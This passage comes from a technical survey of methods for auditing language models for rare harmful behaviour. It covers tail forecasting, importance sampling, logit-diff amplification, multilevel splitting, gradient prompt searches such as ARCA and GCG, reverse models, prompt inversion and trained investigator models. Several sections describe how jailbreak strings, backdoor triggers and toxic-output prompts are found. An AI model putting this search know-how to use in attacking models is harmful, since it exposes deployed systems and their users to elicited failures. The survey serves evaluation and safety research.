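Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 prompts for some behavior, and the tenth-highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁶ while the highest is 10⁻⁴. For simplicity, the auditor fits the line to only these two points. Between the one-in-100 prompt and the one-in-1,000 prompt, the size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4. Because the line is straight, each further tenfold increase multiplies it by two-thirds again. The forecast for the worst of 10,000 prompts is therefore 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%, and for the worst of 100,000 it is 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7%.

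Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological topics. They had a model write 100,000 prompts for each topic so they could compare forecasts from a small subset with the actual maximum in a larger subset. In most of these tests, they measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence as a proxy for the probability of any harmful reply, because computing it takes only a single pass through the model.

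Of the forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sizes tested, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a baseline that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores rather than a line to the highest ten. Forecasts that are too low are worse for safety because they falsely reassure the developer. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude. If 72% of the forecasts were off by less than one order, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 orders on average.

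*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyzed the sources of the method's errors and showed that it typically overestimates risk, which is the safer direction. But missing a rare group of inputs with a high failure rate offsets this bias, and the forecast can then be too low. The triggered prompts are such a group for the medical chatbot. A test of 1,000 prompts from real use has a 90% chance of containing none of them, and the highest elicitation probability in the test would then be 1%, from the dosage questions. An auditor could not tell from those results that 100,000 uses would include about ten prompts that elicit the behavior 90% of the time.

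The forecasts can also help with an inverse query. Jones and colleagues considered an auditor with a fixed budget who can generate attack prompts with either a cheap model or a better, more expensive one. By forecasting the strongest prompt from each, they identified the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that was more often better. Accuracy rose to 79% when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100.

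### Sampling from a model that misbehaves more often

Importance sampling is a standard way to estimate the probability of a rare event. The auditor samples from a different distribution, in which the event is common, and then corrects for the difference. For a fixed input x, let q(y|x) be the probability of response y under a second model, the proposal model. Multiplying and dividing by q leaves the elicitation probability unchanged:

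p(B|x) = Σ p(y|x) B(y) = Σ q(y|x) × [p(y|x)/q(y|x)] × B(y)

The auditor can therefore sample k responses from the proposal model, give each one the weight p(y|x)/q(y|x), add up the weights of those that show the behavior, and divide by k. (The propensity bound, which some models trained to search for prompts use as a reward, is built from the same ratio.)

Suppose a cooking chatbot, asked for a pancake recipe, suggests pickles in one reply out of 10,000. An auditor who sampled 500 replies would probably see no pickles. The auditor instead builds a proposal model that suggests pickles in 20% of its replies, so about 100 of 500 samples from it suggest them. If every such reply is 2,000 times more likely under the proposal model than under the original, each gets a weight of 1/2,000, or 0.0005. The estimate is then 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001, which matches the true rate. Chance variation in the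 count would typically move the estimate by about 9%. To get the same precision from the original chatbot, the auditor would need 1.25 million samples.

The method works less well if the proposal model misbehaves in a different way from the original. Suppose that the original chatbot has two ways of using pickles, and the proposal model strongly prefers one of them:

| Reply | Probability, original chatbot | Probability, proposal model | Weight | Expected number in 500 samples |
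|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickles on top | 0.00004 | 0.2 | 0.0002 | 100 |
| Pickle juice in the batter | 0.00006 | 0.0002 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

About 90% of the time, the sample contains no pickle-juice replies, and the estimate is around 0.00004, less than half the true rate. Most of the rest of the time, it contains one, whose large weight raises the estimate to 0.00064, more than six times the true rate. The estimates average out to the true rate over many repetitions, but an auditor normally runs the procedure once.

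Angell and colleagues make a proposal model by steering the target model's internal activity. They average the activity over safe examples and over unsafe ones, and add a multiple of the difference between the averages to the model's activity as it generates a response. They can also switch to the unsteered model after a certain number of tokens. After the switch, the proposal and target models give each token the same probability, so the remaining tokens don't affect the response's weight. An automatic procedure chooses the steering strength and the switching point using a tenth of the requests.

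On StrongREJECT, 1,000 samples from the proposal model gave estimates that mostly agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples. This comparison left out requests that had produced no harmful response in the direct samples. Across the experiments, which also covered flattery and made-up facts, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and 500 were enough to estimate a probability of around 10⁻⁴. The method also gave much smaller estimates, one of them 5 × 10⁻¹², but direct sampling can't confirm these.

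Angell and colleagues then had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways, without trying to make them more effective. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated elicitation probability of about one in 8 million. With the worst of the 25 rewordings, which asked for "the leading method to encourage" such attitudes, the estimate was 28%. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond when other users word the same request differently.

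Estimates for many wordings are more useful. If F(τ) is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of the 7,725 rewordings and predicted this chance well for the other 70%. The test was easy because a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both groups.

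### Amplifying what training changed

If the auditor has a copy of the model from before some stage of training, the difference between the two copies can show how to make a rare behavior common. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, published in 2025 by an interpretability company, introduced a simple way to do this. A logit is the raw score that a model gives to each possible next token before it converts the scores to probabilities. The method exaggerates the change in every logit:

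amplified logits = logits after + α × (logits after − logits before)

Amplification multiplies each token's probability after training by (probability after/probability before) raised to the power α, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. If training doubled a token's probability from 0.1% to 0.2%, amplifying with α = 3 doubles it about three more times, to roughly 1.6%.

Goodfire fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad, and asked it an unrelated question about a marriage. One in 10,000 responses was harmful. With amplification at α = 0.3, one in 30 was harmful. Amplification can also give an early warning during training. After a stage of reinforcement learning, OLMo 2 1B complied with one harmful request in one of every 100 responses. When 5% of that stage was complete, the model still refused in all 50,000 samples, but the amplified version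 complied in one of every 25. Goodfire recommends the method for detecting behaviors, including those of backdoored models, but warns that it overstates how common they are.

In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri turned amplification into a way to estimate the target model's actual failure rate. They mix the target model's logits with those of a less safe version, measure the failure rate at several mixing levels where failures are frequent enough to count, and extrapolate the trend in the rate's logarithm back to the target model. Reichherzer and colleagues developed this into Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE), which needs judged responses at only one mixing level.

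Reichherzer and colleagues' main example is a version of Qwen3-8B that they fine-tuned to write secure code. The model has to complete a function that compares two secret tokens. It fails if it writes a plain equality test, because the time such a test takes can leak information about the secret. In 2,000 runs, an auditor typically sees no failures either before or after the fine-tuning, and so can't tell whether it helped. They needed a few hundred thousand runs to confirm directly that it did.

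ALE first reverses the fine-tuning. A setting α controls how far the reversal goes. At −1 the model is the fine-tuned one, at 0 it is the model before fine-tuning, and higher values continue in the same direction, toward more failures. ALE then chooses an α at which to measure the failure rate. If α is too low, failures are still too rare to count, and if it is too high, nearly every response fails and the rate no longer changes with α. To find a value in between, ALE measures how far the distribution of responses has moved from that of the original model, which doesn't require a judge. In the example, it chose α = 4.5, where 124 of 1,024 responses failed.

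The last step is to extrapolate from 4.5 down to −1, which requires a slope. Measuring the failure rate P(α) at one point would not normally give one. But P(α) is the sum of the probabilities of all failing responses, so the slope of its logarithm is an average over those responses:

slope of log P(α) = average slope of log p(y|x), taken over the failing responses y

The auditor can use the two models' token probabilities to compute this average for the 124 failures. If it were 1.5, the estimated rate for the fine-tuned model would be (124/1,024) × exp(−5.5 × 1.5), or about 3 in 100,000.

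ALE's estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts in 37 of 41 cases, with true rates as low as a few in 100,000. Reichherzer and colleagues also applied importance sampling to the same failures, and sometimes ran into the pickle-juice problem. On one programming task, none of the programs in the target model's real failures appeared among the amplified ones. The importance sampling estimate was about 77 times too low, while the extrapolated estimate was 1.3 times too high. Importance sampling was more accurate on tasks where the amplified failures included nearly all the real ones, but an auditor can't tell whether they do without the direct count that the method is meant to replace.

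The extrapolation depends on the logarithm of the rate staying close to a straight line all the way to the target, which theory doesn't guarantee. ALE also mainly reduces the number of responses that need judging. On short code expressions, it needed a quarter as many judged responses as a version of Angell and colleagues' method, but nearly as many responses in total (50,200 compared with 56,100). So far, the evidence covers one base model, fixed prompts and short pieces of code.

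### Rare inputs, and estimates that depend on a search

Methods that start from a fixed prompt can't detect a trigger that none of the auditor's prompts contain. Wu and Hilton used the name "low probability estimation" for the harder problem of estimating p(B) over an input distribution when random inputs almost never produce the behavior. They studied models with one, two or four layers that always output the most probable token, so all the randomness was in the input. The inputs were strings of independently chosen tokens, such as random English words, and the behavior was producing one particular target token next.

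They took 4.3 billion samples for each model and input distribution, and chose target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They gave each method only 65,536 runs to estimate each probability. Two of the methods apply importance sampling to inputs, using gradients to build a proposal distribution q(x) that favors inputs likely to produce the target token. These methods weight each input by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the original input distribution.

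The best possible proposal distribution is p(x|B). By Bayes' rule, each input that the auditor draws from it contributes p(B|x) × p(x)/p(x|B) = p(B), so a single sample gives the exact answer. But p(x|B) is also the answer to the distribution form of the inverse query, so an auditor who uses importance sampling to answer a forward query must first solve an inverse one, at least approximately. Wu and Hilton note that an auditor can turn any red-teaming method into an estimator, provided the auditor can compute the ratio p(x)/q(x). One of their methods adapts an algorithm for finding jailbreaks. If the search finds no input that produces the behavior, the estimate is zero, even if many such inputs exist.

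Researchers can sometimes estimate the probability of an output without finding an input that produces it. Wu and Hilton consider a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles any input into a string of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen string, but treating the output as random gives a good estimate of that string's probability, about 2⁻²⁵⁶. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, also from the Alignment Research Center, argues for estimators that don't rely on finding examples, because the input space may be too large to search for every catastrophic failure.

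In their main attempt at such an estimator, Wu and Hilton record the model's final internal activity on ordinary inputs and split each record into two uncorrelated parts. They then pair every first part with every second part, which turns n records into n² artificial ones (about 4.3 billion from 65,536), and count how many would produce the target token. Uncorrelated parts may still depend on each other, in which case some of the combinations could never occur. This method did better than direct sampling but worse than importance sampling.

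### Reaching a rare event in stages

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If every severe failure also passes through milder levels, its probability is a product:

p(severe) = p(level 1) × p(level 2 | level 1) × … × p(severe | last level)

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this method to estimate how often models write extremely long replies, with only black-box access. They ran 1,000 random prompts and kept the 100 with the longest replies. They then made small random changes to these prompts to get 1,000 new ones, rejecting any change that made the reply shorter than the shortest of the 100 they had kept. They repeated the selection and the changes until enough replies reached 20,000 tokens.

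For Claude Sonnet 4.6, at its higher reasoning setting, the cutoffs were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. At each stage, a tenth of the prompts passed the cutoff, and 33.5% of the final set reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimate was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or 0.000335. This took 3,700 runs, and the same number of independent prompts would have produced about one reply that long on average. Eshra and colleagues also compared the method with direct sampling in four cases with higher rates, and the average of five runs was within the 95% confidence interval each time.

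Splitting requires a score that rises as samples get closer to the failure. Length works well for finding very long replies, because a reply must pass 8,000 tokens to reach 20,000. No such score is available for a trigger phrase that has no effect until every word is in place, because incomplete versions of the phrase all score the same.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) applied splitting to Wu and Hilton's problem, but changed the model's internal activity instead of its input text. Their score is the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token. Unlike text, internal activity consists of continuous numbers, so the method can adjust it in small steps. A probability distribution fitted to the activity on ordinary inputs keeps the steps fairly realistic.

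Importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest targets. Wu and Hilton's recombination method tended to estimate too high, especially for the rarest targets. Splitting was less biased, but its errors varied more from one target to the next.

The best method depends on how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. For a true probability p and an estimate r, Wu and Hilton's measure of error is p/r − log(p/r) − 1. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, while one ten times too high scores 1.4. The recombination method beat splitting on this measure. When Parulekar and Liu penalized underestimates and overestimates about equally, splitting did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer model. A developer worried about a catastrophic failure might reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate. Neither result necessarily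 holds for large models, and the patterns of activity that splitting finds may not correspond to any actual text.

### The assumed input distribution

All of these methods can predict a failure rate after release only if the test prompts come from the same distribution as prompts in real use. This condition applies to averages over prompts, not to an estimate for a single prompt. Jones and colleagues assume that the distributions match. They did not test what happens when this is false, and they note that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model. Eshra and colleagues used a second model to help generate their random prompts, and replacing that second model changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. They describe their results as controlled comparisons between models, not as estimates of how common the behavior is in use.

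Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution that gives some probability to every input the model might receive, so that the result depends less on guessing what users will do. But the probabilities can then become extremely small. If every ten-token string is equally likely and the model always gives the same response to the same input, an auditor of Wu and Hilton's models could show that no string causes a failure only by showing that p(B) is below about 10⁻⁴⁷. The smallest probabilities in their experiments were around 10⁻⁹.

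Developers can also keep measuring after release. Jones and colleagues propose tracking the highest elicitation probability among the prompts users send and updating the forecast as more prompts arrive. This makes the forecast less vulnerable to changes in how people use the model, but the developer has to release the model first.

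## Searching for an input token by token, or by running a model backward

An auditor with white-box access can use gradients to search for an input. Gradients work less well on text than on images. A search can improve an image in many small steps because a pixel can become slightly brighter, but it has to change "governor" to "senator" in one step.

Inside the model, each token v does have an embedding eᵥ, a list of numbers, and the output changes smoothly with those numbers. The auditor can therefore compute the gradient g of the log-probability of the desired output with respect to the embedding at one position in the prompt. Replacing token u with token v at that position should change the log-probability by about

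(eᵥ − eᵤ) · g

This first-order approximation is reliable only for small changes, but the embeddings of two tokens are usually far apart. The auditor therefore uses the gradient to choose which swaps to try, then runs the model to find out whether they help. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026), an open-source collection of such search methods, traces the idea to HotFlip, a 2018 attack on text classifiers.

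### ARCA

In a 2023 paper, Jones and colleagues built on this idea with an algorithm called ARCA (Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent). The auditor writes an objective φ(x, y) that scores a prompt x together with an output y. To find a prompt that leads to a particular senator's name, φ is 1 if y is that name and 0 otherwise. To find French prompts that the model continues in English, φ is the sum of two scores, one for how French x is and one for how English y is.

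The search also has to ensure that the model really responds to x with y when the randomness is off. That condition is either true or false, so it has no useful gradient. ARCA replaces it with the log-probability of the output, and maximizes

φ(x, y) + λ log p(y|x)

where λ sets the weight of the second term. If p(y|x) is above 0.5, the condition holds automatically. Every token of y must then have a probability above 0.5, so no other token can be more likely at any step.

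ARCA starts from random tokens and improves one at a time, holding the others fixed. Suppose the desired output is "Rick Scott", the prompt is currently "Florida banana", and ARCA is updating the second token. Trying every replacement would take one run of the model for each of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. ARCA takes a shortcut:

1. It puts several random tokens in the second position, computes the gradient for each, and averages the gradients.
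2. It multiplies the average gradient by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, which ranks all the candidates at once.
3. It computes the exact objective for the few highest-ranked candidates and keeps the best one.

If 30 candidates reach the last step, ARCA needs 30 exact evaluations instead of 50,257. It then moves to another position and continues until the model gives the desired output or the search reaches its iteration limit. AutoPrompt, an earlier method, computes the gradient only at the current token. Jones and colleagues suggest that averaging gradients works better because a single gradient is a poor guide to tokens far from the current one.

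One prompt that ARCA found for "Rick Scott" was "Florida governor". Scott was no longer governor, so the search revealed an outdated fact in the model.

ARCA can also change the output during the search, which helps when the auditor wants any output of a certain kind. The gradient at an output token reflects only that token's effect on later tokens, so ARCA separately computes how likely the token is given the text before it, a step AutoPrompt omits. When the task was to find any non-toxic prompt with a toxic completion, ARCA succeeded reliably and AutoPrompt never did. Jones and colleagues had to score toxicity word by word because the search found text that fooled a neural toxicity classifier.

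They tested ARCA on GPT-2 (762 million parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). One test looked for prompts that produce the names of the 100 US senators, without using any part of the name:

| Model and allowed prompts | ARCA | AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, any tokens | 72% | 58% |
| GPT-2, lowercase only | 55% | 30% |
| GPT-J, any tokens | 58% | 50% |
| GPT-J, lowercase only | 41% | 26% |

A method called GBDA, which optimizes blends of tokens and converts them to text at the end, never exceeded 5%.

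Another test used toxic comments as the desired outputs. When the comments were three tokens long, every method failed more often than it succeeded. Some of these comments may be impossible to produce from any prompt, so Jones and colleagues also calculated success rates using only the comments that at least one run of any method had produced. By this measure, ARCA succeeded 58% of the time on GPT-2, compared with 29% for AutoPrompt and 4% for GBDA. These figures overstate how often all three methods succeed when a suitable prompt exists, because they exclude comments that a prompt could produce but no run did.

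The prompts sometimes worked on other models. Jones and colleagues took 100 prompts that had led GPT-2 to produce toxic comments and gave them to GPT-3, which produced toxic text for 20% of them.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Later in 2023, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) became the best-known method of this kind, after its developers used it to find strings that jailbreak chatbots when added to a harmful request. GCG computes gradients for every position at once, picks random swaps from the highest-ranked replacements, tests a batch of them and keeps the best. This lets it change whichever position helps most instead of working through them in order. According to Ben-Tov and Sharif, GCG came from small modifications to AutoPrompt.

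Many variants have followed, but their developers tested them on different models under different conditions, so the reported improvements are hard to compare. Ben-Tov and Sharif gave 14 methods equal computation on the same jailbreaking task and found that some little-used ones beat the usual defaults. Some of the newer methods need no gradients, so they can also work with black-box access. They change prompts at random or derive new prompts from successful ones.

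### Reverse language models

Another approach is to generate the prompt directly from the output. Unlike an ordinary language model, a reverse language model predicts each token from the ones after it, so it writes a text of T tokens from the end to the beginning:

p(x) = p(x_T) × p(x_T₋₁|x_T) × … × p(x₁|x₂, …, x_T)

A forward model and a reverse model describe the same distribution over texts, because the chain rule of probability applies in either direction. A developer can train a reverse model just by reversing the order of the tokens in the training data. An auditor can then give the reverse model an output and sample text that is likely to come before it.

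Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LEDOM*, trained reverse models with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters on 435 billion tokens. When they gave LEDOM the ending "is the author of Harry Potter", it generated "J.K. Rowling". When they gave it a calculation that multiplied three eggs by seven days, it generated a word problem about a cat that eats three eggs a day.

Reverse prediction is harder to learn. Yin and colleagues also trained ordinary models with the same design and data, and these reached a lower training loss. The larger ordinary model scored 57% on a trivia test, and the matching reverse model scored 39%. They attribute the gap to the structure of language, because a word is generally easier to predict from the words before it than from the words after it.

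Even a small reverse model can be useful for finding prompts. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors Using Reverse Language Models*, Pfau, Infanger and colleagues (2023) trained one with 160 million parameters. They used it to search for prompts that made an ordinary model, Pythia-160m, likely to produce particular toxic statements. The reverse model guided a beam search, which extends several partial prompts at once and keeps the most promising. The resulting prompts made those statements more probable than GCG's prompts did. They were also more likely to work on Llama 2, perhaps because natural text depends less on the peculiarities of one model. The main comparison used a very small target model, so it is weak evidence of how the two methods would compare on a current chatbot.

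The auditor has to check the prompts on the target model because the reverse model answers a slightly different question. It learns which texts usually come before y in its training data:

p_text(x|y) = p_text(x) × p_text(y|x) / p_text(y)

Here p_text(y|x) is how often people follow x with y, while the auditor wants to know how often the target model does. For example, the cooking chatbot occasionally suggests pickles when asked for a pancake recipe. A reverse model that starts from "top the pancakes with pickles" might propose a question about strange toppings, because a person would be more likely to write that sentence after such a question. It might never propose a plain request for a recipe. The auditor can run the proposals through the chatbot and discard those that don't elicit the suggestion, but this can't add prompts the reverse model missed. A backdoor trigger is especially easy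 to miss, since it may never come before the behavior in ordinary text.

One remedy is to train the backward model on the target's own output, as Li and colleagues did. In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) had the target model, Qwen3-0.6B, generate a text of up to 256 tokens from each token in the vocabulary. They trained a new model on the reversed texts, then fine-tuned it on 400 real prompts with the target's responses. They report an exact-match score of 65% on 100 other prompts, using a single response for each. The score fell to 17% when the responses came from Llama-2 7B, which has a different vocabulary.

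The 65% is probably not the share of prompts that the model recovered in full. A fully recovered prompt would score 100% on word overlap, so every overlap measure would average at least 65%, but two of them average slightly less. Suhail and colleagues got a more informative result by running the recovered prompts through the target model. The new responses matched the original responses about as closely as the recovered prompts matched the original prompts.

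### Reconstructing the exact input

After an incident, an auditor may need the exact input that somebody typed, rather than a different prompt with the same effect. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues developed SODA (Sparse One-hot Discrete Adam), a white-box algorithm for recovering that input.

Like GBDA, SODA searches over blends of tokens. For each position i, it keeps a list zᵢ with one score for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the model receives the weighted average of all the token embeddings:

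input at position i = Σ softmax(zᵢ)ᵥ × eᵥ, summed over all tokens v

The weights are continuous, so SODA can adjust them by gradient descent. After each step, it takes the highest-scoring token at every position and tests whether the resulting text reproduces the recorded output. If it does, the search stops.

A search like this easily gets stuck on a blend that fits the output fairly well but doesn't correspond to any real text. To escape such blends, SODA shrinks all the scores toward zero at every step, so that a high early score doesn't become permanent. It also clears the optimizer's memory of past gradients every 50 steps and starts again from new random scores every 1,500 steps. SODA exactly recovered 79.5% of random inputs one to ten tokens long. The rate fell to 44% without the resets and to 20% without the shrinking.

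Skapars and colleagues ran SODA on five models, with random tokens as inputs and up to 100,000 steps for each search. Longer inputs were much harder to recover:

| Model | Vocabulary | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 7 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, 33M parameters | 50,257 | 100% | 98.5% | 86.7% | 13.6% |
| GPT-2, 85M | 50,257 | 99.3% | 93.7% | 29.4% | 0.2% |
| GPT-2, 1.5B | 50,257 | 99.7% | 92.2% | 32.9% | 0.3% |
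| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B | 151,936 | 93.2% | 67.4% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-2.5, 3B | 151,936 | 93.8% | 42.4% | 2.9% | 0.0% |

They conclude that vocabulary affects how hard a model is to invert more than the number of parameters does. The GPT-2 results support this, since the larger model was no harder to invert than the smaller one. But the larger Qwen model was harder to invert than the smaller one at five and seven tokens. The two vocabularies also come from different model families, so other differences between the families could also explain the gap in difficulty between them.

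Real sentences are easier to recover than random tokens. On TinyStories, SODA recovered 95.7% of children's story excerpts of up to ten tokens, and with repeated restarts it recovered some natural inputs as long as 17 tokens. It did not fully recover any of the test inputs of 15 to 24 tokens that contained made-up personal details, though it found a few of the details.

The success rate also depends on how much the auditor knows about the output. The results above assume that the auditor knows the probability of every possible first token of the response. In that setting, SODA recovered 79.5% of the random inputs on TinyStories, GCG 11.8% and ARCA 10.1%. When the auditor had only 25 tokens of text, SODA's rate fell to 3.6%, which was still higher than the others.

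Skapars and colleagues suggest using SODA to investigate a disputed output. Suppose somebody publishes an offensive reply and attributes it to a company's chatbot. The company could search for an input that produces the reply. Finding one would show that the chatbot can produce it, but that proves little, because a user can get a chatbot to write almost anything by asking it to repeat a sentence. The company would want the original input. If it has the token probabilities, a match is strong evidence that it has found that input, since SODA produced no false matches in tests with full probabilities. If the search fails, the input may be longer than the company assumed, or SODA may have missed it.

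This would rarely work today. A screenshot doesn't include token probabilities, and a company that had stored them would probably have stored the prompt too. The text-only version of SODA assumes the chatbot always chose its most likely token, which is unusual. Most real prompts are also longer than the ones SODA can recover.

Other kinds of records make the task easier. Nazir (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, used token probabilities from several steps of the response, which in one case raised exact recovery from 17% to 60%. The model's internal activity is even more informative. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely produce different internal activity.

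If the auditor has a record of this activity at every position, recovering the prompt is straightforward. The activity at the first position depends only on the first token, so the auditor can try each token in the vocabulary until one matches, then do the same for each later position. A ten-token GPT-2 prompt would take at most about 500,000 attempts, compared with 10⁴⁷ for trying every combination. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) tried to recover ten-token GPT-2 prompts from the activity in the last layer using gradients. The method recovered 66.9% of them exactly, and 97.5% with more candidate tokens at each position.

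### Unnatural prompts and the cost of fluency

Output text alone usually doesn't identify a single input, because many prompts can lead to the same response. Skapars and colleagues measured how often SODA found the wrong input for this reason, using inputs of up to three tokens. When they gave it ten tokens of output, about half of the inputs it reported as matches reproduced the text but were not the original. With 50 tokens, every reported match was the original input.

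Many of these prompts are gibberish, though any of them will do for an auditor who only wants to know whether an output is possible. In the trivia test by Nando Tezoh and colleagues, the original question for the answer "Roger Federer" asked who had won the most Wimbledon singles titles. A version of GCG that also tried to keep the prompt natural returned "pua Federawre yakkenpreuddel", to which the model answered "Federer". An auditor learns very little from this prompt about which of real users' questions would get that answer.

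The usual remedy is a fluency penalty, which lowers the score of a prompt that a language model finds improbable. For a prompt of n tokens, the search then maximizes

log p(y|x) + (λ/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ|x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over the tokens of x

A larger λ gives more natural prompts, but they usually produce the output less reliably. Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), which builds on GCG, runs the search with several values of λ and keeps the best prompt for each, so the auditor can see how much reliability drops as the prompts become more natural.

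*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tested EPO on short stories in which it could change one sentence. In one story, a politician proposes a healthcare plan, and economists find it either "rash" or "sound". EPO had to make "rash" the more likely ending. A person might have written that the politician ignored all expert advice. EPO wrote "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache", which makes "rash" more likely in its medical sense. This met the objective but gave the auditor no information about how the model evaluates healthcare plans.

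A fluency penalty can also trap a search that changes one token at a time. Getting from "hot dog" to "ice cream" requires passing through "ice dog" or "hot cream", and the penalty discourages both. Graham and colleagues reduced this problem by periodically having a language model rewrite the candidates, which can change several words together. *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (2026) describes another solution, which is to start the search from a real, readable passage so that the penalty only has to keep the text from gradually becoming ungrammatical.

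Nando Tezoh and colleagues used a reverse model to write the starting question. With this start, GCG with a fluency penalty produced far more fluent prompts, but those prompts made the answer less likely than the original questions did. Their own sampling method also started from the reverse model's question, then proposed small edits and accepted or rejected each one according to how probable the question and answer were together. An AI judge preferred its questions for 329 of the 371 answers, although the competing methods in that comparison had started from random tokens.

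Whether a fluency penalty helps depends on the kind of input the auditor is looking for. When Skapars and colleagues added one to SODA, its success rate rose from 95.7% to 98.1% on excerpts from children's stories but fell from 79.5% to 75.3% on random tokens. The penalty therefore suits an auditor who wants to know which ordinary questions cause a failure. It is riskier when the input could be a meaningless string chosen by an attacker, because the penalty steers the search away from such strings.

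## Models trained to find inputs that elicit a behavior

An investigator model is a language model trained to take a stated behavior and write prompts likely to elicit it. Training one takes a lot of computation, but afterwards it can propose prompts for a new behavior just by generating text. A token-by-token search, by contrast, has to start over for each behavior, and earlier runs don't speed up later ones.

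The idea grew out of automated red-teaming. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) prompted one language model to write questions for a chatbot and used a classifier to identify offensive replies. They also trained the question writer by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's many attempts and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. As Li and colleagues note, this kind of training targeted harmful behavior in general. An auditor could not give the trained model a particular reply and ask for questions that lead to it.

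### Three stages of training

Li and colleagues' investigator takes a particular response y and generates a prompt x. They fine-tuned it from Llama-3.1 8B, which was also the main target.

The first stage trains the investigator to predict prompts from the target's responses to them. One experiment used a million excerpts of web text as prompts. In principle, this stage is already enough to answer the distribution form of the inverse query. If each prompt x is drawn from a distribution p(x) and the target generates a response y to it, an investigator that fits these pairs perfectly will, when given y, write x with probability p(x|y).

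The target rarely produces the responses an auditor worries about, so the training pairs contain few examples of them. The investigator has to extrapolate, and its prompts match the topic of a response more often than they elicit it. For a response about teaching strategies, it wrote prompts about education that did not reliably lead to that response. It found a working prompt for only 2.6% of a set of 574 threats and other harmful sentences, even with 25 attempts at each.

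The second stage uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of outputs, one better than the other. The investigator writes several prompts for the same response, and these are compared by how likely they make the response, based on the target's token probabilities. Training then raises the probability of the better prompt relative to the worse one, while keeping the investigator fairly close to its starting point. Success on the harmful sentences rose to 98.8%, but the investigator also converged on "repeat after me" during this stage.

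The third stage makes that strategy less rewarding. Li and colleagues train a series of investigators, and from the second onward the reward is

log p(y|x) − λ log π_prev(x|y)

where π_prev(x|y) is the probability that the earlier investigators, averaged together, would write the prompt x. A prompt they would often write earns less. Consider the phrase "over the lazy dog". The target will produce it if asked to repeat it, but also if the prompt is "The quick brown fox jumps". Once the first investigator has settled on repetition, the penalty pushes the next one toward something else. In the web-text experiment, a later investigator learned to put a table of facts before the text it wanted, and another learned to write natural lead-ins. The auditor then uses all the investigators together. Li and colleagues call these rounds Frank-Wolfe iterations because they match an optimization algorithm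 of that name from 1956.

### What the training optimizes

All three stages serve one objective. For a given response y, the ideal investigator π(x|y) maximizes

Σ π(x|y) [log p(y|x) − β₁ log π(x|y) + β₂ log p(x)], summed over all prompts x

The first term rewards prompts that produce the response. The second rewards diversity, since it is larger when the investigator spreads its probability over many prompts. The third penalizes disfluent prompts, with p(x) taken from the target model.

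When β₁ and β₂ are both 1, the objective simplifies. By Bayes' rule, p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y), so the sum becomes

log p(y) − Σ π(x|y) log [π(x|y) / p(x|y)]

The investigator can't affect log p(y). The remaining sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best investigator therefore generates each prompt x with probability p(x|y).

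With other weights, the best investigator writes each prompt with probability proportional to

p(y|x)^(1/β₁) × p(x)^(β₂/β₁)

For web text, Li and colleagues set β₁ to 0.6 and β₂ to 0.1, which makes the exponents about 1.67 and 0.17. These weights favor strong prompts much more than common ones. In the medical chatbot example, suppose for simplicity that each of the three kinds of prompt is a single prompt. With equal weights of 1, the ideal investigator would write the triggered prompt 31% of the time, which is its true share of the dangerous replies. With the web-text weights, it would write that prompt 99.9% of the time. Such an investigator is good for proving that a behavior can occur, but its prompts are a poor guide to the ones that usually cause it. Even equal weights rely on the probability the target model assigns to each prompt, which may differ from how often users send it.

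### How well the investigators worked

Li and colleagues tested the stages on 4,096 responses to web text. Scores closer to zero mean the prompts made the response more likely.

| Investigator | Average score | Score of the best of several prompts | Diversity (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | −1.23 | −0.84 | 0.90 |
| With preference training | −0.92 | −0.62 | 0.40 |
| All rounds together | −1.15 | −0.53 | 1.43 |

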